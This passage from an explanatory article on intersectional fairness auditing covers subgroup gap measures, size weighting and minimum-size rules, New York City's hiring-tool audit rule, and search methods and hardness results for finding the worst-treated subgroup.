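The same change can also improve one of these measures and worsen the other. The bank could remove the southern racial gap by making its classifier less accurate for the group with the lower error rate there, so that it misclassified 35% of each group. The worst racial gap would fall from 20 points to zero, but the worst branch's error rate would rise from 30% to 35%.

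Li and colleagues base their choice on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off group. They treat a model's errors as something that society distributes, and ask how the worst-off subgroup fares. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) also suggests moving from equality to sufficiency, which requires the classifier to work well enough for every group. A practical advantage is that the auditor doesn't need S, which helps because many organizations have no record of their applicants' race. The disadvantage is that a high error rate may only mean that some people are hard to predict. If repayment at the northern branch depends heavily on an unpredictable harvest, no classifier could do much better there.

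When the auditor compares G with the whole population, G has to be a group with some claim to equal treatment, which is a good reason to build it from protected attributes. The features that define G matter less when the auditor compares races inside it, because any gap found is a racial gap even if G is defined by something arbitrary, such as wearing hats.

Comparing G with the whole population also understates the difference, because G is part of the population. The difference from the overall average equals the difference from everyone else multiplied by 1 − P(G). At the bank that refuses all Black women, their error rate is 100% and the overall rate is 50%, a difference of 50 points. The other three groups together have an error rate of 33%, so the difference from everyone else is 67 points. For a subgroup with 90% of the population, the difference from the overall average is only a tenth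 of the difference from everyone else.

### Differences and ratios

Ratios are better than differences at exposing large relative disparities in rare outcomes. Error rates of 1% and 2% are one percentage point apart, as are rates of 30% and 31%, but the first pair differs by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of only 1.03. However, ratios depend on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. Error rates of 1% and 2% correspond to accuracies of 99% and 98%, whose ratio is only 1.01, while the difference is one point either way.

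Ratios also break down when a rate is zero. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. One question describes a Black man and a white woman and asks which of them was trying to buy drugs, with "can't answer" as a third option. Half of the questions give too little information to tell, so the correct answer is "can't answer". They counted an answer as favorable if it went against the stereotype, and compared subgroups that combined race with gender or with economic status.

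The study's ratio measure, called differential fairness, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' probabilities of a favorable answer. A value of 0 means that all subgroups have equal probabilities, and 0.69 means that the highest is twice the lowest. The study also calculated a size-weighted difference from the overall rate. Across the 24 combinations of six models, two datasets and two kinds of question, the ratio measure was infinite in 13, while the size-weighted difference was never above 0.03.

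Infinite values were most common for the questions with too little information (8 of 12). Most models rightly declined to choose, so favorable answers were rare and some subgroups received none. If one subgroup gets no favorable answers out of 200 and another gets one, the difference is half a percentage point, but the ratio is infinite.

The size-weighted differences can be small even when a model treats a subgroup very badly. The datasets use 15 racial and ethnic labels, which make 30 subgroups when combined with two genders. If these subgroups are equally common, each has about 3% of the questions, so its size-weighted difference cannot exceed about 0.03. When the text contained the answer, Llama-3 had a size-weighted difference of only 0.02 for race and gender. But its ratio measure was 2.37, which means that one subgroup was almost 11 times as likely as another to get a favorable answer.

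An auditor can prevent infinite ratios by adding a small notional number of outcomes to every subgroup before dividing. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* warns that when there are many attributes, the number added determines the result. Publishing each subgroup's rate and number of people is safer, because readers can then calculate both the difference and the ratio.

### Which mistakes to count

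In the version of the gerrymandering example where repayment is a coin flip, the misclassification rate is 50% in every subgroup the auditor can build from race and gender. An auditor who compares misclassification rates will therefore miss the 100-point gap in false positive rates between Black men and Black women, whatever family, comparison or minimum mass they choose.

The overall misclassification rate is worth checking alongside the false positive and false negative rates, because it can differ between groups even when those two rates match. Suppose two groups both have a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 12.5%, but 20% of people in the first group would default and 60% in the second. Their misclassification rates are then 15% and 20%. It is debatable whether this is unfair, because good payers face the same error rate in both groups, as do bad payers, but the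 classifier misclassifies a larger share of the second group.

Separate rates also require more data. A false positive rate is calculated only from people who would default. If a subgroup has 5% of a bank's 1,000 applicants and a fifth of them would default, the rate comes from 10 people, split between two demographic groups. For false positives, Kearns and colleagues therefore weight by the share of the population that is both in the subgroup and has a negative label, which is 0.01 in this example instead of 0.05. An auditor who uses a hard minimum mass has to apply it to the people included in the rate.

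### A hard minimum or a sliding weight

A hard minimum γ treats all subgroups above it alike and ignores all those below it. A subgroup with 5.1% of the population has full protection when γ is 0.05, and one with 4.9% has none. The size-weighted gap avoids this jump by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its mass. In the version by Kearns and colleagues, the classifier passes if the following holds for every G in the family, where ε is the tolerance:

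P(G) × | rate in G − rate in the whole population | ≤ ε

For error rates, multiplying the left side by the total number of people gives how many more or fewer mistakes the classifier makes on the subgroup than it would at the average rate. With 10,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.01, every subgroup may have up to 100 excess mistakes. That is a difference of 2 percentage points in a subgroup of 5,000 people, but it allows the classifier to be wrong about everyone in a subgroup of 100.

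Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If one group is a tenth the size of another, the classifier may treat the smaller group ten times as badly and still pass. Once a group's share falls below the tolerance, there is effectively no limit on how badly the classifier may treat it. They argue that this violates a principle they call minimal justice, which holds that the standard should not be lower for some groups, especially those with a history of discrimination.

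They also argue that the weight discourages organizations from collecting data. Suppose a model's accuracy is 15% for one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its size-weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the organization collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the size-weighted gap becomes 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014) and the model fails, although its predictions haven't changed. The overall accuracy would also fall as the group's share rose, so the correct figure is about 0.11. A hard minimum creates the same incentive, since an organization can keep a group below γ by collecting little data on it. In both cases, the auditor can largely remove the problem by taking each group's share from a census or the full list of applicants instead of the test data.

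Size weighting can also hide a large disparity when the positive outcome is rare. Suppose half of a company's applicants are women, and it hires 1% of all applicants but no women. The size-weighted gap in hiring rates is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. An auditor can correct for this by dividing the gap by both the share of people accepted and the share rejected. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that the result equals the difference between the subgroup's share of the accepted and its share of the rejected. Here that is 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.505, because women are 50.5% of the rejected applicants and none of those hired. For any one classifier, both measures are largest for the same subgroup, so an auditor can search with either and report the one that is easier to interpret.

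Khani and colleagues put these measures into one formula, the maximum weighted loss discrepancy:

MWLD(w) = max over G of w(G) × | average loss in G − average loss in the whole population |

If the loss counts mistakes, the average loss is the misclassification rate. The weight w(G) sets how much each group matters. A weight of 1 for a few named groups and 0 for all others gives ordinary parity between those groups and the population. A weight of 1 for groups larger than γ and 0 for smaller ones sets a hard minimum size, and a weight equal to P(G) gives the size-weighted gap.

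Khani and colleagues proved that no method can estimate the worst error gap from a sample if every group has the same weight, regardless of size. A classifier that never errs has a gap of zero, while one that errs on one person in a billion has a gap of almost 100 percentage points, because the people it misclassifies are also a group. No realistic sample can distinguish the two classifiers.

Estimation becomes possible if the weight is P(G)^k, with 0 < k ≤ 1. At k = 1/2, the one-in-a-billion group has a weight of about 0.00003, so missing it hardly changes the result. A smaller k protects small groups more but requires much more data. The table shows how far a subgroup's rate may be from the population's under three rules.

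| Subgroup's share of the population | Weight P(G), tolerance 0.01 | Weight √P(G), tolerance 0.01 | Hard minimum of 5%, tolerance 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 1.4 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 3.2 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 4.5 points | 5 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 10 points | no limit |
| 0.1% | no limit | 32 points | no limit |

The theorem allows groups to depend on a person's label as well as their features, which limits its use. If the loss counts mistakes and the overall error rate L is at most 50%, the group with the largest discrepancy is the set of all misclassified people. This group makes up a fraction L of the population and has an error rate of 100%, so its discrepancy is L^k × (1 − L). Every classifier with an error rate of 20% therefore scores 0.16 at k = 1 and 0.36 at k = 1/2, whether its mistakes fall evenly on everyone or mostly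 on Black women. Auditors can estimate this score, but they could also calculate it from the overall error rate alone.

Khani and colleagues acknowledge that considering all groups could be too demanding, and offer a version restricted to groups defined by sensitive attributes. With k = 1/2, the auditor can bound the gap for every such group. The auditor calculates the error rate for each complete combination of sensitive attributes, then the standard deviation of these rates, weighted by size. No group built from those attributes can differ from the average by more than this standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's share of the population. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a group with a quarter of the population is within 10 points of the average, but a group with 1% could be 50 points away.

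### Setting the minimum

Li and colleagues suggest basing the minimum size on a proxy group that the auditor definitely wants to protect. Their example is a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the auditor wants good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race, they find the smallest of these racial groups, which makes up 5% of the data, and set the minimum at 5%. The resulting guarantee also covers every other group at least that large, including groups that nobody specified in advance.

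That calculation suits a measure of the worst group's error. For a racial gap inside G, the minimum size applies to all patients aged 50 or over, so the smallest racial group among them can be smaller. An auditor who copies the 5% figure will check many more subsets than necessary. They could instead set γ to the share of patients aged 50 or over and separately require a minimum number of people from each race.

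If there is no obvious proxy group, the auditor can instead use the certificate of robustness, which is the smallest γ that keeps the worst gap within a chosen tolerance. In the earlier example with five equal cells, whose signed gaps ran from +0.30 to −0.30, the smallest γ is just over 0.4 for a tolerance of 15 points and just over 0.6 for a tolerance of 10. The auditor still has to choose a number, but a bank's managers may find it easier to name a tolerable gap than a share of customers to ignore.

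A subgroup's percentage of the sample is a poor guide to whether it has enough data, because 2% is 20 people in a sample of 1,000 but 20,000 in a sample of a million. The auditor therefore needs one minimum size to decide which groups matter and another, set as a number of people, to decide which groups have enough data.

### The groups below the minimum

New York City's rules on hiring software let auditors exclude small categories from some calculations. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit rule, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, requires an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The ratio is the category's selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate. The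 auditor may omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants.

The rule took effect in May 2023, and the published text shows no amendment since. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists faulty complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. In a November note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects the department to enforce the rule more aggressively under its new commissioner and advises companies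 to inventory their automated hiring tools.

In the city's own worked example, the exclusion can hide the lowest impact ratio. The tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, so their impact ratio is 0.789. That is the only ratio in the table below four-fifths, the American rule of thumb. But these women are only 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor may omit their ratio. The lowest remaining ratio is then 0.806, for Black men, which is above four-fifths. The auditor could also leave out Native Americans as a whole, since there are only 41 of them.

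The same figures show why an auditor might want the exclusion. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their impact ratio would have been 0.90. But a percentage cutoff is a crude fix. In the city's second example, a category of four people makes up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to report its ratio.

The main objection to any minimum size is that it leaves out the smallest groups, which may also be the worst off. Himmelreich and colleagues show how quickly groups shrink as attributes are combined. Three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities already produce 2,592 groups. Statistics also can't settle which groups matter morally. Except for their sizes, a formula makes no distinction between Native American women and people born before the 16th of the month. If an auditor ignores Native American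 women because there are 17 of them, it is for lack of evidence, not because they have a weaker claim to fair treatment.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* concedes that the technical approach is inadequate because it neglects small subgroups, but argues that evaluating every subgroup an auditor can evaluate still has merit. This is reasonable as long as the auditor lists the groups that the audit left out. New York's requirement to publish the excluded groups' sizes and selection rates partly meets this condition.

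An audit can still include the 17 Native American women in a larger subset, as with the Black women over 60 in the earlier example. Women make up 46% of the applicants, and the tool selects 41.2% of Native American women and 47.1% of other women, a gap of 5.9 points. Selecting one more Native American woman would have closed that gap, so using the larger subset does not strengthen the evidence about them.

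Himmelreich and colleagues would hold every group to the same standard and change the burden of proof instead. They require the classifier's accuracy in each group to be above some level, such as 70%. Their "optimist" passes the classifier unless the data show that some group falls below that level, while their "pessimist" fails it unless the data show that every group is above it. Suppose the classifier is right about 15 people in a group of 20, or 75%. Given chance variation, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 91%, so the optimist would accept the result and the pessimist would not. With the same accuracy in a group of 1,000, both would accept it.

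For small groups, the optimist's rule works much like a size floor, because a few records are rarely enough to prove that a classifier is bad. The pessimist's rule gives organizations a reason to collect more data about small groups, since that is the only way to pass. With 2,592 groups, however, almost any classifier would fail it, because many of the groups would have few or no members in the data.

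## Searching for the worst subgroup

After the auditor has fixed the subgroup family, the comparison and the minimum size, calculating the largest gap can still be hard, because the family may contain far more subgroups than the data contain people. Methods that are certain to find the largest gap may take too long, and quicker methods can miss it.

### Checking every subgroup

The simplest method is to calculate the gap in every subgroup and keep the largest. For each yes-or-no attribute, a combination can require a "yes", require a "no", or leave the attribute free, so d attributes produce 3^d combinations, including the whole population. The table assumes a computer that checks a million subgroups per second.

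| Yes-or-no attributes | Combinations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |

A subgroup can fix an attribute at one of its k values or leave it unrestricted, which gives k + 1 options. Sex, nine racial categories and ten age bands therefore give 3 × 10 × 11 = 330 combinations, which are trivial to search. But the count grows quickly as attributes are added. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) counted 5.77 billion subgroups across 14 attributes from US Census data. Their dataset for Hawaii and Maine has 13,837 records, so there are over 400,000 subgroups per record.

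A hard minimum size greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. Adding a condition never enlarges a subgroup, so once a combination falls below γ, the auditor can skip every combination that adds conditions to it. Suppose there are 20 attributes, each splitting the population in half independently of the others, and γ is 5%. Four conditions leave 6.25% of the population and five leave 3.1%, so only combinations with at most four conditions qualify. There are 87,441 of these, out of 3.5 billion. The reduction is smaller with real attributes, because a condition that most people meet, such as having no disability, hardly shrinks a subgroup.

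Enumeration also works with any definition of the gap. The auditor can compare races inside each subgroup, use false positive rates, or require a minimum number of people from each race without changing the search. Each of the faster methods works with only some of these definitions.

### Turning the search into a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that searching for a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to a familiar problem in machine learning. In the simplest case, which compares approval rates, any subgroup G defines a rule that predicts "approved" for everyone in G and "refused" for everyone else. If the bank approves members of G unusually often, this rule predicts the bank's decisions better than chance.

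Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, give an exact formula for this link:

share of correct guesses = chance level + 2 × P(G) × (approval rate in G − overall approval rate)

The chance level is how often the rule would be right if the decisions had nothing to do with G. The rest of the rule's accuracy is twice the size-weighted gap, with its sign. If the bank approves half of all applicants, the chance level is 50% for every subgroup, so the subgroup whose rule guesses best also has the largest positive size-weighted gap. When the bank approves only Black men and white women, Black men are a quarter of the applicants and have an approval rate of 100%, against 50% overall, so their size-weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The formula gives 50% + 2 × 12.5% = 75%, which is correct because the rule guesses wrongly only for white women, a quarter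 of the applicants. If the gap is negative, the opposite guess does better than chance.

The corresponding learning problem is called weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that the family may contain no perfect rule, and "weak" means that the learner only has to find a rule somewhat better than chance whenever such a rule exists. Kearns and colleagues proved that a method for either problem yields a method for the other, with some loss of precision.

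If the approval rate is not 50%, the chance level depends on the size of G, so the best guesser need not have the largest gap. Hsu and colleagues therefore search among subgroups of one size at a time, since the chance level is then the same for all of them. With linear thresholds on continuous features, they step through a range of sizes and keep the best result. If the steps are one percentage point apart, the size-weighted gap they find falls short of the true maximum by at most two percentage points plus the learner's error.

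### A search with costs

For false positives, Kearns and colleagues give every person a cost and look for the subgroup with the lowest total. People with a positive label cost nothing, because they cannot be false positives. To find a subgroup with a high false positive rate among n people, the auditor gives each person with a negative label this cost:

cost of including a person = (overall false positive rate − 1 if the classifier flags them, or 0 if it does not) / n

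Each false positive in the subgroup lowers the total, each true negative raises it, and people outside the subgroup don't affect it. A subgroup's total equals the negative of its size-weighted gap. A second search with all signs reversed finds subgroups with an unusually low false positive rate.

Suppose a court's classifier flags defendants as likely to reoffend. Of the eight defendants below, six do not reoffend, and the classifier flags three of those six, so the overall false positive rate is 50%.

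| Defendant | Race and gender | Reoffends | Flagged | Cost × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black woman | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| 2 | Black woman | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| 3 | Black man | No | No | +0.5 |
| 4 | Black man | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | White woman | No | No | +0.5 |
| 6 | White woman | Yes | No | 0 |
| 7 | White man | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| 8 | White man | No | No | +0.5 |

Black women have a total of −1, Black defendants −0.5 and women −0.5. No other combination of race and gender has a negative total, so Black women are the worst subgroup, with a size-weighted gap of 1/8 = 0.125. The definition gives the same answer: Black women who do not reoffend are 2/8 of the defendants, and their false positive rate is 50 percentage points above the average, which gives 2/8 × 0.5 = 0.125.

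The same method works for misclassification rates. Each person's cost is then (overall misclassification rate − 1)/n if the classifier is wrong about them, and (overall misclassification rate)/n if it is right.

We can add up the costs by hand for eight people, but Kearns and colleagues had 18 numerical attributes, so they used linear regression as a shortcut. They fitted a formula that predicts each person's cost from their protected attributes, then put everyone with a negative predicted cost into the subgroup. For the six defendants with nonzero costs above, the regression predicts −0.25 for Black women, zero for Black men and white women, and +0.25 for white men, so it finds the right subgroup. This search is very fast, and the team published its code as GerryFair. They also used it as half of a training method in which a classifier repeatedly responds to the subgroups the auditor finds.

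### What the hardness results rule out

Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple families, so auditing is too. Kearns and colleagues proved that, both for combinations of yes-or-no attributes and for linear thresholds, there are populations that no method can audit in polynomial time, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

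This result rules out a method that is both fast and reliable on every possible dataset, but a particular bank's data may be easy. It also matters little when there are few attributes, because enumeration is then quick. Kearns and colleagues point out that people routinely train accurate classifiers on problems that are hard in the worst case, and that their equivalence holds for each population separately, so a learning method that works well on a given dataset can also audit it. The difficulty is only in finding the subgroup, since anyone with the data can check a named subgroup's gap by counting.

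Hsu and colleagues examined whether the problem remains when the data are well-behaved. In their setting, the features follow independent bell curves (a Gaussian distribution) and the subgroups are half-spaces. A half-space, also called a linear threshold, contains the people on one side of a flat boundary in the space of features.

Hsu and colleagues found an efficient method for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the point that represents the average person when each feature has mean zero. For any fixed tolerance, the method finds a subgroup whose gap in approval rates is within that tolerance of the largest, in time polynomial in the number of attributes. The degree of the polynomial grows as the tolerance shrinks, so high precision takes a lot of computing time. Other researchers have developed tests for whether data have the properties that such methods need. If the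 data pass and the audit finds nothing, the method guarantees that no subgroup in the family has a gap much above the tolerance.

That guarantee covers very little of what an auditor of lending or hiring wants to know. Every half-space through the origin contains exactly half of a Gaussian population, so the family has no small subgroups. Race and gender also aren't Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues describe combinations as more natural for auditing, but leave them to future work.

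For half-spaces in general, they proved that no polynomial-time auditor can tell whether an unfair subgroup exists, let alone identify it, assuming that the learning with errors problem is hard, as cryptographers widely believe. The proof uses a classifier that approves people in thin alternating stripes along a secret direction in the feature space, with a little noise. Its decisions look random to anyone who doesn't know the direction, but a half-space whose boundary runs along the stripes has a slightly unusual approval rate. No polynomial-time method can distinguish this classifier from one that treats every half-space identically. A bank is unlikely to build such a classifier by accident, so the result matters more if an organization wants to hide discrimination from auditors.

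Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the impossibility to half-spaces through the origin. They showed that no polynomial-time method can meet a tolerance that shrinks faster than roughly 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows. The efficient method of 2024 is consistent with this because it works for a fixed tolerance, such as five points, but the 2024 result can be improved only slightly.

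### Comparing two groups inside a subgroup

The methods so far compare a subgroup with the whole population. The worst-subgroup gap instead compares two demographic groups within each subgroup. In 2019, Gitiaux and Rangwala built an auditor that makes this kind of comparison in three steps.

The auditor first reweights the records, using a small neural network to choose weights that make the mix of features in group s as similar as possible to everyone else's. In a simulation with 5,000 records and a planted disparity, these weights gave more accurate estimates than weights calculated from the exact probabilities. Estimates made without reweighting were biased.

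It then looks for places where attribute and outcome coincide. They coincide for a person who is in group s and has the outcome, such as a high-risk rating, and for a person who is outside group s and does not have it. If the outcome is unrelated to group membership, this happens half the time. More generally, once both groups have the same features,

P(attribute and outcome coincide given features x) = 1/2 + δ(x)/2

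where δ(x) is the signed gap, now in outcome rates. If the rates are 30% and 10%, attribute and outcome coincide for 30% of group s and 90% of the others, an average of 60%. A learning algorithm that predicts where they coincide is therefore locating the people for whom δ is positive. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that this search, too, is equivalent to agnostic learning, so it is just as hard in the worst case.

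The resulting subgroup may be too broad, because it can mix people who face a large gap with people who face a small one or none. In the last step, the auditor gradually raises the weight w on everyone for whom attribute and outcome do not coincide, and refits the prediction each time. Including someone improves the fit only if their signed gap δ(x) is above (w − 1)/(w + 1). This cutoff is similar to η in the formula for the tail average, and it rises with w. The auditor stops when the subgroup has shrunk to the minimum size.

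The five equal cells used earlier, with signed gaps of +0.30, +0.10, 0, −0.10 and −0.30, illustrate the last step. When w is 1, the subgroup contains the first two cells, and the third is optional because including it doesn't change the prediction. Raising w above 1 excludes the third cell, raising it above 1.22 also excludes the second, and raising it above 1.86 leaves the subgroup empty. If γ is 0.2, the auditor correctly stops with the first cell alone.

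Gitiaux and Rangwala applied the method to COMPAS scores for about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, counting scores from 8 to 10 as high risk. The features were prior felonies, the degree of the current charge, age, and juvenile felonies and misdemeanors. They trained the auditor on 70% of the records, measured the result on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits.

| | Rated high risk: African American | Rated high risk: others | Prior felonies: African American | Prior felonies: others |
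|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 14% | 5% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Subgroup found | 6% | 2% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The threefold disparity among defendants with little criminal history comes from the second row. The ratio among all defendants is almost as large, but African Americans in that larger population also had more prior felonies on average, which could explain some of the disparity. The two groups have similar records within the subgroup, so criminal history explains little of the difference there. The auditor found no evidence of a disparity when gender was the sensitive attribute.

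Using a ratio instead of a difference changes which group ranks as worse. The difference is 4 percentage points in the subgroup and 9 among all defendants, so an auditor who measured differences would have ranked the whole population as worse. The 6% figure also varied considerably between splits, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The audit measured decisions, not errors, so it does not show that the ratings were wrong more often for African Americans. To audit errors, we can replace the outcome "rated high risk" with "misclassified". The formula above then gives the signed gap in misclassification rates.

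### Splitting the population with a tree

Another shortcut is a decision tree in which each split uses the feature that makes the gap differ most between the resulting parts. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) used such a tree to compare two classifiers and look for subgroups where the racial gap in false positive rates was much larger for one classifier than for the other. The tree stops growing when a further split would create a subgroup below a minimum size or when no remaining difference is statistically significant.

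They compared COMPAS with a simple rule that flags defendants based on their number of prior offenses. The two had similar accuracy, 66% and 64%, but disagreed about 32% of defendants. The tree divided the defendants into seven subgroups by sex, age and degree of charge. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the simple rule. The same measure can audit a single classifier by comparing it with one that flags nobody. The second classifier's false positive rate is zero for every race, so the comparison reduces to the ordinary racial gap for the first.

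A tree-based audit can find its own cut points for numerical features. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents one that handles continuous, ordered and categorical features directly. Earlier tools such as SliceFinder require the auditor to cut continuous features into bands, and a badly placed age band can hide a gap. But a tree is greedy, meaning it never revises an early split, so it can miss a subgroup that only a different first split would have revealed.

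### Finding the true maximum with an integer program

Němeček and colleagues returned to the exact problem with a measure they call Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD). It compares two sets of people, such as those a bank approves and those it refuses, and looks for the combination of attributes whose share of one set differs most from its share of the other:

MSD = max over G of | share of the first set in G − share of the second set in G |

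They write the search as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each possible condition j, such as "woman" or "over 60", the variable u_j is 1 if the rule includes that condition and 0 if not. The data supply x_ij, which is 1 if person i meets condition j. The variable z_i is 1 if person i belongs to the subgroup. The program maximizes the difference in shares, subject to three constraints:

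- z_i ≤ 1 − u_j(1 − x_ij) for every condition j, which excludes anyone who fails a condition in the rule
- z_i ≥ 1 − Σ_j u_j(1 − x_ij), which includes anyone who meets them all
- Σ_i z_i ≥ N, which sets a minimum number of people

General-purpose software can solve such programs without checking every rule. It calculates an upper limit on the discrepancy for a batch of rules, such as all those that include "woman", and discards the batch if the limit is below the largest discrepancy found so far. When the search finishes, the subgroup it returns has the largest discrepancy in the data. If time runs out first, the software can still report the worst subgroup found so far and an upper limit on how much worse any other could be.

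Němeček and colleagues tested the program on ten datasets from the 2018 US Census survey. The datasets had 13,837 to 378,817 records, 4 to 14 protected attributes, and 1,229 to 5.77 billion subgroups. They required at least ten people in a subgroup and allowed ten minutes for each run. They used five sample sizes and five random seeds per dataset, and 13 of the 250 runs did not finish, all on three datasets with many attributes and many records. Two heuristic rule learners never found a larger discrepancy than the program, and their results often varied from run to run.

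Five of the datasets compared Californians with different recorded outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000, and five compared the populations of two states. None of these tests audited a classifier, so the run times are only a rough guide to how long an audit would take. An auditor with too many records can take a random sample, since the number of records needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

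To apply MSD to errors, we compare the people the classifier misclassified with everyone else. The bank misclassified 150 of its 1,000 applicants. If 30 of those mistakes concern a subgroup of 100 people, the subgroup makes up 30/150 = 20% of the misclassified applicants and 70/850 = 8.2% of the rest, a discrepancy of 11.8 points. The conversion from *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* divides the size-weighted gap, 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.015, by 0.15 × 0.85 and gives the same result, 0.118. For false positives, the auditor keeps only people with a negative label and compares those the classifier flagged with those it did not.

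Like the size-weighted gap, MSD favors large subgroups. An auditor who prefers a hard minimum size can borrow an idea from Hsu and colleagues and run the program separately for subgroups of similar size, for example those with 5% to 6% of the population, then those with 6% to 7%. Within each narrow band, the weighting hardly affects the ranking.

The program can also search for racial gaps inside subgroups if we combine it with Gitiaux and Rangwala's reweighting, which matches the two racial groups' features. We then count each person as +1 if race and error coincide and −1 if they do not. A subgroup's weighted total, divided by the population's total weight, is its racial gap multiplied by its mass. This is a sum over the people in the subgroup, so the same kind of program can maximize it.

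*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) presents free Python software that runs the search. The user supplies a table, a list of protected attributes and the name of a yes-or-no column, which for an error audit would record whether the classifier was wrong. In the paper's example with invented races, a bank accepts the same proportion of every race and every age group but rejects all "blue" people aged 18 or under. The software returns that subgroup with an MSD of 0.111. The MSD is small even though the bank rejects the whole subgroup, because it measures the difference between the subgroup's share of rejected applicants, which is a ninth, and its share of accepted applicants, which is zero. An auditor should therefore report the subgroup's own error rate alongside the MSD.

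The developers compare their software with other toolkits. They say Fairlearn measures gaps only for groups the user has already chosen, while AI Fairness 360 and FairTest can search for subgroups but are not guaranteed to find the worst one.

Hsu and colleagues warn that even exact commercial solvers can occasionally report that no solution exists when one does, because they get part of their speed from shortcuts and rounded arithmetic. If a solver finds a subgroup, the auditor can confirm its error gap by counting, but it is much harder to confirm that no other subgroup has a larger gap.

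### Which method suits which data

| Situation | Suitable method | What the result establishes about these records |
|---|---|---|
| Few attributes, or a high minimum size | Enumeration | The largest gap, under any definition |
| Many categorical attributes | Integer program | The largest size-weighted gap, if the solver finishes |
| Many numerical attributes whose effects add up | Regression on costs | A lower bound |
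| Racial gaps among people with similar features | Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor | A lower bound |
| Mixed features without obvious cut points | Decision tree | A lower bound |

An auditor should start with enumeration, because many real audits involve only a few sensitive attributes. If that takes too long, the integer program is the next choice for categorical data. The remaining methods are most useful when the features are numerical or there are too many of them for an exact search.

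A heuristic gives a lower bound on the worst gap in the data. The worst gap is at least as large as the gap for any subgroup the heuristic finds, but a failed search doesn't show that it is small. In the example of the bank with 400 applicants who would all repay, the bank's mistakes cancel out by race and by gender, so a linear regression on those two attributes predicts a cost of zero for everyone and finds no subgroup. A tree that splits on differences in the overall error rate stops immediately, because the rate is 50% on both sides of either split. Enumeration needs to check only nine combinations to find that the bank is wrong about every Black woman.

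Both heuristics would work with small changes. The regression succeeds if the auditor adds a column for Black women, and the tree succeeds if it compares races within each part, because splitting by gender then reveals a 100-point gap on each side. But auditors can't anticipate every pattern that would need such a change. They can at least test a heuristic by altering the recorded decisions so that a known subgroup has a large gap, then checking whether the search finds it. If a heuristic search finds no large gap, the auditor should report the largest gap it found and the method used, without calling that gap the maximum.

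## Separating a real gap from sampling noise

An auditor measures gaps in a sample but wants to know the gaps among everyone the classifier will be used on. Part of every measured gap comes from chance, and a search for the worst subgroup tends to pick subgroups where chance has made the gap larger. Limiting the subgroup family prevents the 100-point gaps that appear when every subset counts as a subgroup, but chance can still produce large gaps in a limited family even when the population has none.

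### Why the largest estimated gap is too large

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 people and the classifier's true error rate is 20% for everyone, so every true gap is zero. A subgroup with a mass of 0.01 has 100 members, and we can assume that 50 belong to group s and 50 do not. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is then:

standard error of the gap = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.08

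A gap of 8 percentage points in one such subgroup is therefore unremarkable, but an auditor who checks many subgroups and keeps the largest gap will see a much larger one. The table uses the normal approximation and treats the subgroups' chance errors as independent.

| Subgroups checked | Typical largest gap | Largest gap in the unluckiest 1 in 20 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 16 points or more |
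| 10 | 15 points | 22 points or more |
| 100 | 22 points | 28 points or more |
| 1,000 | 27 points | 32 points or more |
| 10,000 | 32 points | 36 points or more |

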